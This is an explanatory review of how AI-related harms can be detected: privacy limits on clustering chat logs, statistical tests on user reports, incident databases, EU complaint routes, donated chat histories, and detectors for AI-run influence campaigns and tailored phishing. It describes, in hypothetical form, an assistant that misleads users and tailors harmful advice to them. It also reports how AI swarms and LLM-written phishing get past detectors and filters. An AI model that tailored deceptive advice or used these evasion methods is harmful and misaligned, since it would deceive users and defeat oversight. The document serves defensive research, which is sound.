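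The guarantee protects a harmful conversation just as it protects any other. Let E contain every report that would lead an investigator to raise an alarm, and suppose a report on data without the harm does so 1% of the time. With δ close to zero, adding one harmful record can increase that chance to at most e^ε × 1%. Each further record multiplies the limit by e^ε again, so for m harmful records

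chance of an alarm ≤ e^(mε) × 1%

With ε = 1, the limits are:

| Harmful records | Highest possible chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 | no limit from this formula |

For five records, the formula gives a limit of 148%, which rules nothing out. These limits come from a comparison with data that lacks the harmful conversations. If the comparison were instead with data in which the same conversations went well, each conversation would count as two changes, a removal and an addition, and the limit for one conversation would be 7.4%.

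These limits apply to anyone who has only the private report, however skilled, but not to a company searching its own raw logs.

An investigator who knows what to look for can reach the detection limits with a simple count. Suppose software counts the harmful conversations correctly, adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1, which gives ε = 1, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 3.9. With no real cases, the chance of an alarm is 1%. It rises to 2.7% with one case, 20% with three, and 83% with five. So an investigator can find a handful of cases even under strong privacy, if someone has already defined the harm.

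### Urania and the November 2026 Gemini study

Clustering without a prior definition of the harm requires more data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google built *URANIA*, a differentially private counterpart to Clio. Its clustering algorithm adds noise and releases only the cluster centers, not which conversations belong to each. The system then adds noise to each cluster's size and skips any cluster whose noisy size falls below a threshold.

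A language model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and assigns each conversation up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and selects the most frequent. Another language model writes the cluster's summary from those keywords alone. This prevents the summary from repeating someone's private details, but a harm can appear in it only if the list has words for that harm and enough of the sampled conversations are assigned them.

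In November 2026, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to create or edit images (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*). They published results on roughly 800 clusters, some quite specific, such as pictures of people crying with celebrities in convenience stores at night. They left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

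The study's privacy guarantee is much stronger than in the table above, with a total ε of at most 0.04 and δ = 0. One harmful conversation could raise a 1% chance of an alarm to at most 1.04%, and 50 could raise it to at most 7.4%. This limit doesn't reach 100% until about 115 conversations. Random sampling probably provides some of the protection, since a conversation outside the sample can't affect the report. Such strict privacy suits a study of popular uses, but it would make the report nearly useless for finding a harm that affected a dozen people.

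Urania and the Gemini study treat each conversation as a separate record. If an assistant misleads the same user in five conversations, that counts as five records, which makes the harm easier to detect than if all of that user's conversations counted as one. If the privacy guarantee instead protected all of a person's conversations together, with ε = 1 per person, a report could reveal harm to one user at most 2.7% of the time, even if it occurred in a hundred conversations.

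### Calliope's keyword threshold

*Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, October 2026), another Google system, does not use embeddings. A language model writes a summary and a few keywords for each conversation. Calliope counts each keyword across all conversations, adds noise to the counts, and keeps only the keywords whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. A language model proposes topics based on the remaining keywords, then assigns each conversation to one topic or to none. The process repeats within each topic to produce subtopics. As in Urania, the privacy guarantee covers single conversations, and Cohen and colleagues leave protection for all of a person's conversations together to future work.

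If each conversation can contribute at most c keywords, the threshold is

c × (1 + ln(c/δ)/ε), rounded up to a whole number

The formula ensures that the keywords found in only one conversation have a chance of at most δ, in total, of getting through. Stronger privacy means a smaller ε or δ, and either raises the threshold. With c = 5, ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, it is 83. Because the noise is random, a keyword's chance of surviving rises gradually as its count approaches that number:

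| Conversations with the keyword | Chance that it survives |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 1.5 in a million |
| 60 | 0.5% |
| 83 | 45% |
| 100 | 98% |

So if a behavior occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations, it would take about 10 million conversations to make it nearly certain that a keyword for it survives. A sample of 300,000 is enough for a 95% chance of containing the behavior at least once. The threshold can be higher in practice. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues divided ε evenly between the levels of the topic hierarchy, then between counting keywords and estimating topic sizes. With three levels and a total ε of 1, each keyword count gets a sixth of the total, and the threshold rises to roughly 500.

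That is far more than the five cases needed for a simple count, because Calliope has to find words that nobody listed beforehand. It needs enough noise to cover all the keywords a conversation might contribute, and a threshold high enough to hide words unique to one person. When few keywords pass the threshold, the language model relies on general knowledge to propose topics, which produces a coarser list of ordinary subjects.

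Calliope may handle tailoring better than Clio in one respect. Its keywords can include specific names, such as those of software libraries, because the threshold keeps rare names off the list. If the name of the overpriced supplement appeared in enough conversations, it could therefore make the list and link the runner's conversation to the tired parent's.

Cohen and colleagues compared the three systems on six public datasets, including film reviews and banking questions. A language model judge matched conversations to the right cluster description much more often with Calliope than with Urania. On the largest dataset, Calliope cost about $175 to run and Urania cost $40. They measured how coherent the clusters were and how well the descriptions fit, but not how many rare topics each system lost.

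## Counting user reports, and collecting users' own records

Clustering groups conversations mostly by what users asked for, so it tends to miss harmful answers to ordinary questions. User reports can reveal such answers, because people file them when they think something went wrong. But one report rarely proves much. For example, a rejected mortgage applicant can't tell from her own case whether the lender made a routine decision or rejects people like her unusually often.

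### How reports become evidence

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose testing for such patterns as reports arrive. The analyst chooses a factor β, such as 2, and looks for groups whose share of reports is more than β times their share of users. If men under 30 made up 10% of the people taking a drug, a test with β = 2 would look for evidence that they account for more than 20% of the reports of a side effect.

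The test is sequential, meaning that the analyst checks after every report and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Repeating an ordinary significance test in this way would eventually produce a false alarm, so Dai and colleagues compare three tests that allow for repeated checking. The one they favor works like betting. The analyst starts with an imaginary $1 for each group and, before each report arrives, chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1. The report then multiplies the group's money by

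- 1 + λ(1 − βu) if it comes from the group
- 1 − λβu if it doesn't

If the group's true share of reports is no more than βu, the money isn't expected to grow, whatever the stakes. The chance that it ever reaches $K is then at most 1/K. To keep the total risk of a false alarm across 29 groups to at most 10%, the analyst flags a group when its money reaches $290.

A group might account for many reports simply because its members complain more readily. Dai and colleagues deal with this using the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of actual harms. It links reports to harm as follows:

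s / u = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate for all users. Relative reporting is the group's report-to-incidence ratio divided by the ratio for all users. Suppose the test shows that s/u is at least 1.75, and the analyst assumes that the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most 1.25 times the average. The group's rate of harm is then at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The assumption about reporting needs outside support, because the analyst can't tell from the reports how many harms went unreported.

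### The vaccine and mortgage results

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, a US government database to which patients, health professionals and manufacturers report possible side effects. They ran the tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order the reports arrived in 2021. Each of the 29 groups was a combination of age and sex.

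With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8, around the time that the youngest of them became eligible for the vaccine. With β = 3, it flagged the two groups after 80 and 302 reports. Dai and colleagues suggest that this may be less data than researchers actually needed to identify young men as the group most affected. However, the test used only reports that mentioned myocarditis, so it depended on someone having already identified myocarditis as a possible problem.

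The mortgage example used real lending data from 2019, covering 183,000 applicants to three of the largest US lenders, but simulated reports. The harm was a rejection despite a healthy ratio of debt to income, and the 115 groups combined race, sex and age. Dai and colleagues simulated three patterns of reporting among rejected applicants. The betting test needed the following number of reports, on average, to flag its first group:

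| Who reports | β = 1.2 | β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 16,425 |
| Every rejected applicant | 519 | 9,977 |
| Mostly applicants with struggling finances | 403 | 4,629 |

With β = 1.2, the first groups flagged had suffered the harm 65% to 70% more often than average, so the test found real disparities even when many reports came from people the lender had good reason to reject. A quicker, approximate test was less reliable. In one simulation with β = 1.6, it stopped after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had suffered the harm only 5% more often than average.

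These simulations are generous about how many people report. In the first pattern, 90% of the harmed applicants do so.

### Where tailoring breaks the test

A rejected applicant knows about the rejection, but a nurse who gets a low salary figure because she is a recent arrival never sees the figure that other nurses get, so she has no reason to file a report. Users who like the harmful advice they receive also have no reason to report it.

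Suppose an assistant has a million users and harms one group four times as often as everyone else, but members of that group report each harm only a quarter as often:

| | Affected group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Users harmed | 800 (4%) | 9,800 (1%) |
| Share of harms reported | 5% | 20% |
| Reports | 40 | 1,960 |

The group makes up 2% of users and files 2% of the 2,000 reports, so it looks normal. Collecting more reports doesn't help, because the group's share would still be 2% with ten times as many. If its members reported only 2% of the harms they experienced, they would file 16 of 1,976 reports, or 0.8%, and the group would look safer than average.

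The test can therefore support a claim that a group suffers more harm, but if it doesn't flag a group, that is weak evidence that the group doesn't suffer more. A survey could fill the gap. If researchers questioned 1,000 random members of the group and 1,000 other users, they would expect to find about 40 harmed people in the first sample and 10 in the second. But the survey would miss people like the nurse, who wouldn't recognize the harm when asked about it.

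Tailoring also makes reports harder to match. Myocarditis is a diagnosis, so reports of it share a word that software can search for, but complaints about the overpriced supplement may not share one. If a test needs 60 reports in one category, and the complaints are spread evenly over 50 pretexts, about 3,000 people have to complain before any category has enough. The analyst could instead pool every complaint about the assistant, but unrelated complaints would dilute the group's share.

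Even with matching reports, the analyst can only test groups that the database records. The vaccine database doesn't include race or ethnicity, so Dai and colleagues couldn't test for differences between ethnic groups. They also needed the share of vaccinated people in each group. Government figures listed age and sex separately, so they estimated the share for young men by multiplying the two shares. For an AI assistant, the relevant trait may be recorded in a note in the user's stored memory. The company could look up that note for each complaint and count how many users have a similar one, but an outside organization that collects complaints could not.

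The betting test needs more reports to flag a smaller group. Suppose the group is again harmed four times as often as everyone else, but now reports at the same rate. Suppose also that the analyst tests 10,000 groups with β = 2 and a 5% total risk of a false alarm. Even with the best possible stakes, the test needs about 930 reports on average to flag a group that makes up 2% of users, and about 79,000 to flag one that makes up 0.02%.

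### Incident databases and missing data

Most public information about harm from AI comes instead from databases that rely largely on news coverage, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A harm usually has to interest a journalist before it appears in them. Two frameworks published in 2026 offer ways to draw conclusions from such incomplete records.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow from the surveillance of infectious diseases. They point out that a rise in recorded incidents could mean more harm per use, more use, or more reporting. Their framework places each type of harm in one of six phases:

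1. no evidenced occurrence
2. rare occurrence
3. rapid expansion, unmitigated
4. endemic, unmitigated
5. endemic, mitigated
6. rare, mitigated

They define the first phase as an absence of evidence, which may only mean that nobody has detected the harm.

Abraham and colleagues tried the framework on self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report collisions, so they could compare those reports with the news-based record. The news-based record contained 75 incidents in more than ten years, with none in 57% of months, and incidents appeared in it 170 days late on average. They concluded that statistical models could not determine the phase from such data, and that a panel of experts should decide with the models' help.

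*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) has the analyst estimate harm and exposure separately. The analyst uses direct measurements if they exist, combines partial sources if they don't, and turns to expert judgment as a last resort. If the plausible range still spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate, which keeps missing data from being mistaken for an absence of harm.

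One example from Mengesha and colleagues concerns chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, in conversations with US users who seek support. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, and only six of them described individual cases. Using OpenAI's published figures and other sources, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations that year. This estimate is rough and probably too high, because they applied the failure rate that OpenAI measured on particularly challenging conversations to all conversations in which users sought support, including those with other companies' chatbots. But even if the true number were only 40,000, the database would have recorded a tiny fraction of them.

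Mengesha and colleagues conclude that some harms are "too diffuse, private or personal to be reported", and that measuring them requires surveys and data from the companies. For other harms, they recommend comparing one period with the next, since a constant reporting bias cancels out. Tailoring could change that bias. If an update doubled the number of people harmed but tailored the advice to each user so well that the share who noticed the harm fell by half, the number of reports would stay the same.

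### Complaints under the EU AI Act

Under Article 85 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act. The authority must take complaints into account in its work.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 determines where many of these complaints go. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude fit that description. The AI Office also supervises AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. These include Facebook, YouTube and Google Search, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google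 and Meta systems*. A complaint can lead the AI Office to use its powers, such as demanding documents or inspecting premises, but doesn't oblige it to.

The Office now has an online form for complaints about these systems, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. It requires complainants to identify themselves, name the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged infringement in detail. This suits someone who already suspects a specific violation, but it is much less useful for finding patterns, because a user may not know that other people get better advice, and bad advice isn't in itself an infringement. The form also doesn't require age, occupation or anything about the user's stored memory, so a test like Dai and colleagues' would depend on what complainants happened to mention.

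Complaints about other AI systems go to national authorities, and many countries were slow to appoint them. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of a contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Denmark still had no supervisor when the Act's transparency rules took effect in August. The chairman of the country's Data Ethics Council said that a citizen who found an unlabeled deepfake had no real way to complain, B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

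The Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but from providers rather than users. For AI systems, as opposed to the models they run on, the duty covers only those the Act classes as high-risk, and the rules for that class now start in December 2027 at the earliest. Mengesha and colleagues add that reports go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

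### Donated records of ads and prices

Researchers who study advertising and online prices faced a similar problem before chatbots became popular. Two people can visit the same website and see different ads or prices, and neither knows what the other saw. One solution is data donation, in which volunteers give researchers records of what a service showed them. The researchers compare the records, so the volunteers don't need to notice anything wrong.

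Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, used the accounts and cookies of more than 300 people to run searches on 16 shopping and travel sites. They ran the same searches from browsers with no user history to see how much the results varied without personalization. They found some form of personalization on nine of the sites.

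*What Twitter Knows* (Wei, Stamos and colleagues, 2020) collected the data files that 231 people had downloaded from their own Twitter accounts. The files listed the ads each person had been shown and the criteria advertisers had used to target that person. The study found that several little-studied practices were common, including advertisers uploading lists of specific people to target.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes such studies easier by entitling people to a copy of their data. *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* (2026) uses donated copies to compare what platforms collect under different subscription plans, and cites earlier work that used such copies to study ad targeting and recommendation algorithms.

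Researchers can also record what people do as it happens, instead of relying on a company's export. *Exposed* (2025) draws on a YouGov panel whose members receive reward points for installing a browser extension or phone app that records the websites they visit. Members can pause the software at any time, so the record may have gaps.

### How far the method carries over to chat logs

Several research groups now collect donated chat histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) gathered histories from 300 people who had requested their data under the GDPR. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses a larger collection of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, or about 160 per person. The donors also gave their age, gender and country, so researchers can compare groups, which isn't possible with anonymous logs.

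A full history is particularly useful for studying tailoring. If an assistant tells someone to stop a prescribed medicine because of complaints in past chats, a donor's history would show the connection, which would not be visible in a random sample of single conversations.

Donated histories might also supply a rough report-to-incidence ratio for each group, which Dai and colleagues' test lacks. The ChatGPT export includes the user's ratings of individual answers, which donors to the *Bowling with ChatGPT* collection could choose to share. Researchers could read a sample of conversations, count the harmful answers, and check how many the user had rated badly. The ratio would be very rough for small groups, and a rating takes less effort than a formal complaint.

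The main weakness of collecting users' records is the small number of donors. If a harm affects 1 in 1,000 users, a random sample of 1,252 people has a 71% chance of including at least one of them. For a harm that affects 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 1%. A group that makes up 2% of users would have about 25 members among the donors, which could be enough to detect a large difference in treatment if researchers know which 25 to look at. Donors also aren't a random sample. Many come from paid crowdsourcing sites, and people with the most sensitive conversations may be the least willing to share them.

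Chat logs are also harder to compare than ads or prices. Hannak and colleagues could compare the price of one hotel room, but two donors have rarely asked the same question in the same words. The Twitter files included the targeting criteria for each ad, whereas a chat history doesn't show why the assistant gave a particular answer. The records in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), for example, consist of a user number, session title, session number, time and text. Researchers can recover some of the missing context, as *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) does by using donated conversations to study what ChatGPT stores in its memory.

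Privacy protections remove more information. The four-country collection replaces names, places and other details with general labels, which could erase the fact that triggered the tailoring, such as where the nurse came from. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) leaves its Indian donors' caste out of the analysis because predicting it is especially sensitive, so the study can't show whether an assistant treats castes differently. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), which uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories bought through a data company, reports only aggregate results.

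These precautions are reasonable, since people tell chatbots very private things, but they make it hard to combine collections. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) keeps its donated logs on secure servers, shares them with no other party, and will delete them within three years of the study's end. If five teams each had one donor with the same problem, each team might never learn about the other four cases.

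A closer copy of the pricing study would have volunteers ask their own assistants the same question, with memory switched on, and donate the answers. Suppose nurses ask what salary to request. If the suggested salaries have a standard deviation of $5,000 within each group, and a note in memory that a nurse recently arrived lowers the suggestion by $3,000 on average, then comparing 44 recently arrived nurses with 44 others would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 5% significance. The researchers would still have to rule out legitimate reasons for the difference, such as less experience, and they could only find differences in answers to questions they had thought to ask.

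### Tools for auditing one's own recommendations

Users often have theories about why they see something. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this*, give the example of a woman who thinks she sees a jewelry ad because of her gender. They built a tool that lets people without technical skills test such theories. A language model invents a person with a weekly schedule and browsing history, then creates versions of that person that differ mainly in one attribute, such as age. The tool loads each version's data into a browser, visits real websites and collects the ads. A language model then rates which age group each ad seems to target, and the user compares the results.

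In a test on 205 websites with 805 ads, the tool identified ads with 96.5% accuracy. Very different invented people received significantly different ads, and similar ones received similar ads. Fifteen volunteers then used the tool and found links between personal attributes and the ads. This suggests that ordinary people can run such an audit, but 15 volunteers are too few to show how often their conclusions would be right. Expert reviewers noticed some stereotyping in the invented people. If the model gives every invented older man a browsing history full of golf and medicine, the ads may reflect that history more than his age.

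Chen and colleagues argue that professional audits concentrate on the most popular websites and questions, and miss many things that individual users want to check. With a similar tool for chatbots, the nurse could compare the salary figures an assistant gives to several versions of herself. But she would have to suspect a problem first. One person's result also reveals little about how many others are affected unless people share what they find.

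## Detecting campaigns and phishing when no two messages match

Reports and donated records come from the people who receive messages, but when somebody uses AI to deceive others, investigators can also study the senders. A propaganda campaign needs many accounts pushing the same claim, and a fraudster usually needs many targets, so their messages tend to be repetitive. AI can remove some of that repetition by writing every message from scratch.

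### How coordination detectors work

Most coordination detectors build a network of accounts. They compare every pair of accounts and count how often their posts match, such as by sharing the same link within an hour. They then connect matching accounts, weight each connection, and flag the accounts in the most tightly connected groups.

The weight has to allow for how much each account posts, since two busy news channels covering the same war will match many times a day without any arrangement between them. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, divide the number of matches by the volume of posts. If channels i and j wrote nᵢ and nⱼ original posts, and cᵢⱼ pairs of those posts match, the weight of the tie is

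wᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ / √(nᵢ × nⱼ)

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Two news channels with 700 posts each and 35 matches between them have a tie of 0.05, while two small channels with 98 posts each and 28 matches have a tie of 0.29. When the researchers used raw match counts instead, large ordinary channels ranked above the fake ones.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue that AI weakens this approach. They describe a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories that pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content. One operator could run thousands of these accounts. Realistic profile pictures, fitting slang and irregular posting times could hide the synchrony that older detectors look for, and the swarm could adapt its message to each community's beliefs.

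Their main technical remedy is still a coordination detector. They want platforms to scan live traffic continuously for "statistically anomalous coordination patterns", although they expect operators to adapt, for instance by imitating genuine grassroots movements. So they aim to make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover, not to stop them all. This makes sense if accounts with a shared goal can't avoid resembling each other in some way, but the article is a policy argument and doesn't measure how much resemblance remains, as TeleTwin does.

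### Fictional campaigns among real channels

Real campaigns make poor tests because outsiders rarely know for certain which accounts took part. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted on Telegram, a messaging service, between March and August 2025. About a fifth concerned the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. They then added fake channels to their copy of the data, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to a campaign.

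Each fake channel imitated the voice of a real one. Every day it published ten ordinary posts about the news and usually four more that pushed the campaign's claim. All the claims were fictional. Some concerned invented organizations, such as a relief group that supposedly diverted aid convoys, and others were vague rumors without distinctive names. A language model wrote all the fake channels' posts. The researchers tried 20 kinds of campaign, most with ten fake channels, and generated each kind three times.

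They tested five detectors, which counted the following as a match:

- **Identical text:** two channels post the same text within an hour.
- **Shared links:** two channels post the same link within an hour.
- **Synchrony:** two channels post in the same two-minute intervals more often than their activity would predict.
- **Similar wording:** two posts within six hours of each other share many words and word pairs.
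- **Similar meaning:** two posts within six hours of each other have embeddings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. The embedding model covers both English and Russian, so it can match a post with its translation.

The table gives each detector's AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign channel scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

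| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| As above, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Half in Russian, half in English, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
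| Paraphrased vague claims, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague claims in each channel's own voice, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The detectors for identical text, shared links and synchronized posting each work very well on the kind of repetition they measure, but no better than chance without it. The detector for similar wording still partly works on paraphrased posts, and it works better on larger campaigns. For paraphrased posts spread over six hours, its AUC was 0.95 with twenty fake channels and 0.63 with five.

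Detecting posts with similar meaning is much more robust. This method found every campaign that posted four times a day, whatever the style, timing, language or size. So new wording alone doesn't hide a campaign from this kind of detector, as long as the accounts keep making the same claim.

### Why quiet campaigns get lost

At one campaign post a day, the results for similar meaning are of little practical use, despite respectable AUCs. An AUC of 0.94 means that about 6% of the real channels, or roughly 12 of 195, outrank a typical campaign channel, which is enough to fill an analyst's list of the ten most suspicious. With an AUC of 0.87, about 25 real channels do. The share of the ten highest-scoring channels that belonged to the campaign (the precision) was only 0.10 for paraphrased posts and 0.03 for posts in each channel's own voice. An analyst who checked those ten channels would find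 about one fake in the first case and usually none in the second.

Fake channels are harder to detect when they post less campaign material, because the weight of a tie between two channels rises with the share of their posts that match. In a week, a channel with four campaign posts a day publishes 28 of them, along with 70 ordinary posts. If each campaign post matches one post from every other fake channel, each tie weighs 28/98, and the five strongest add up to a score of 1.43. With one campaign post a day, each tie weighs 7/77 and the score is 0.45. Among the real channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured in one July week, the median score was 0.14, but a tenth scored above 0.44, so a fake channel with one campaign post a day looks about as coordinated as the most repetitive real channels.

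Lowering the threshold catches quiet campaigns at the expense of real channels. To find eight of the ten channels in the quiet own-voice campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of real channels, or about 32. The errors were very uneven:

| Real channels | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
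| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

Channels that relay the same news agencies or state outlets naturally resemble each other, so the detector mistakes them for a campaign. Which community is at risk of being flagged can depend on the detector. During the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, the similar-wording detector flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. The data include only eight Israeli channels, so the percentages are rough. Still, a platform that acted on these flags automatically would penalize some political communities far more than others.

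Detection may work less well against tailored campaigns than it did in the experiment, where all the fake channels in a campaign made the same claim. If a swarm told each community something different, as Schroeder and colleagues expect, a detector that looks for similar meaning would have less to match. But Antonakaki and Ioannidis used only public posts. A platform can also compare the devices and network addresses that accounts log in from, which may repeat even if the claims don't.

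### When AI also writes the ordinary posts

Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing detectors in simulated networks of AI agents, because defenders can't see how a real swarm makes decisions. TeleTwin includes such a simulation. A language model played 100 of the real channels, working from examples of their earlier posts, while 20 official and state-media channels repeated their real messages. The researchers then added a campaign.

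Every detector failed. The detector based on similar meaning had perfectly identified a paraphrased campaign with four posts a day among real channels, but here its AUC for that campaign fell to about 0.6. Across the simulated campaigns, catching 80% of the fake channels meant also flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels.

The simulated channels were far too alike. Even without a campaign, their median score for similar meaning was 6.1, about 40 times that of the same channels in reality, because they all reacted to the same news in the style of the same model. The fake channels also published about 45 ordinary posts a day in the simulation instead of 10, which lowers the total for their campaign posts from 1.43 to about 0.40. That dilution would make a loud campaign hard to find even among real channels, but with a median of 6.1, the campaign would have been impossible to pick out even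 at the undiluted 1.43.

This is mainly a problem with the simulation. A simple classifier could distinguish the simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96, so a detector's failure there is weak evidence of how it would perform on Telegram today. But if many people let a few models write their posts, real accounts could also become more alike, and campaigns would stand out less.

A campaign's members can also be hard to tell from the people it persuades. In the simulation, between 10 and 15 ordinary channels that followed fake ones began to restate the campaign's claim in their own words, and the detector flagged many of them too. Investigators can't separate the two groups by similar content, so they would need other evidence, such as the age of an account or who made the claim first.

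### Why phishing filters miss tailored emails

Phishing emails trick people into opening a link, paying money or revealing information, often by appearing to come from a trusted sender. They go to private inboxes, so no outsider can compare them all, and each email provider sees only the messages it handles.

Traditional filters depend on someone having seen the attack before. A signature filter computes a short code, called a hash, from a known malicious file, link or message and blocks anything with the same code. Changing one character changes the hash. Near-duplicate filters tolerate small edits by measuring how many words or phrases two messages share, but messages written from scratch for different readers may share few. Rule-based filters, such as SpamAssassin and Rspamd, add up points for suspicious features and act when the total is high enough.

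*PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) tested several filters on 14,672 emails that a language model wrote for 681 real researchers, based on their public profiles. Each email impersonated a real organization and invited the researcher to something that suited their interests. Rspamd caught 0.29% of the emails and SpamAssassin 0.15%. Rspamd had caught 51% of ordinary phishing emails from 2015 to 2023, so its performance fell sharply, but SpamAssassin had caught only 2.5% of those. The rules that fired most often check for formatting and delivery problems, such as an implausible date or invisible text, which a well-formed email doesn't have.

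The researchers never sent these emails to the people profiled, and the links led nowhere, so the filters could make little use of server and website reputations. In a small but more realistic field test, three volunteers received 87 similar emails in their own inboxes, and their university's filter caught three of the emails.

Filters that learn from examples can do better, but sometimes by relying on superficial features. One academic detector, HelpHed, caught 96% of the 14,672 emails, though it flagged 15% of harmless ones in another test. Liu and colleagues then had a model rearrange 500 of the phishing emails, moving the greeting, the story and the link while keeping the claimed sender and the purpose. HelpHed caught 1.6% of the rearranged emails, so it had apparently relied on such features.

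Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar instability when they compared ten detectors in *SoK*. Nine did worse on phishing emails written by AI than on those written by people. The two sets of emails came from different sources, which may explain part of the gap. But detection also changed a lot when the researchers gave different models the same instructions. On emails by a DeepSeek model, one detector caught 7.4% and another caught 87.8%. A detector's good result on one model's phishing is therefore weak evidence that it will catch phishing written by another model.

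### Click rates and detection by language models

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) measured how people respond to tailored emails. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and explained the deception afterwards. Their software searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile and composed an email. The profile was accurate and sufficiently detailed in 88% of cases.

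| Type of email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Control, adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated AI | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. The control emails were also worse in ways other than being less personal, so the gap between 12% and 54% doesn't measure the effect of tailoring alone. The human experts did just as well as the AI even though they used the same broadly appealing research project for everyone.

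Other evidence on whether tailored messages persuade better is mixed. Among the studies that Chen and colleagues review, one found that emails written by people worked better than a model's, while another reported that personalized AI phishing more than doubled user engagement. Heiding and colleagues spent about four cents on each automated email, while doing the work by hand took 34 minutes, so a fraudster can afford to tailor every email even if the gain is small. A filter that looks for copies will miss these emails whether or not tailoring makes them more persuasive.

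It is also unclear how common individually tailored fraud is. Chen and colleagues report that KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, found signs of AI use in 82.6% of the phishing emails it analyzed. They also cite FBI data that link language models to $10.3 million in reported phishing losses in 2025. Neither figure measures how many emails were written for a single reader, since AI can also polish a letter sent to a million people. AI providers could count requests for letters to named individuals, but they would miss fraudsters who run models on their own computers.

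Heiding and colleagues also asked language models to judge 381 emails one at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that Anthropic has since replaced, recognized 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails. It caught every phishing email written by AI or human experts, and the ten it missed were ordinary phishing emails from online databases. It flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but with so small a sample, its true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 15%, which would make it unusable as a filter for a real inbox.

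The result also depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from the same period, recognized only 15% of the AI-written emails that the researchers had sent to participants. Both Claude and the participants often mentioned the sender's address when explaining their suspicions. The researchers had to send their emails from an unofficial address, so both may have been reacting to the address rather than the text.

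### What still repeats in real phishing

A tailored story still has to lead the reader to something the fraudster can use. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, examined 2.9 million phishing emails reported between June 2025 and June 2026 by members of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition. The researchers started with 3.8 million emails and removed exact copies and incomplete messages, so exact copies made up less than a quarter of the reports.

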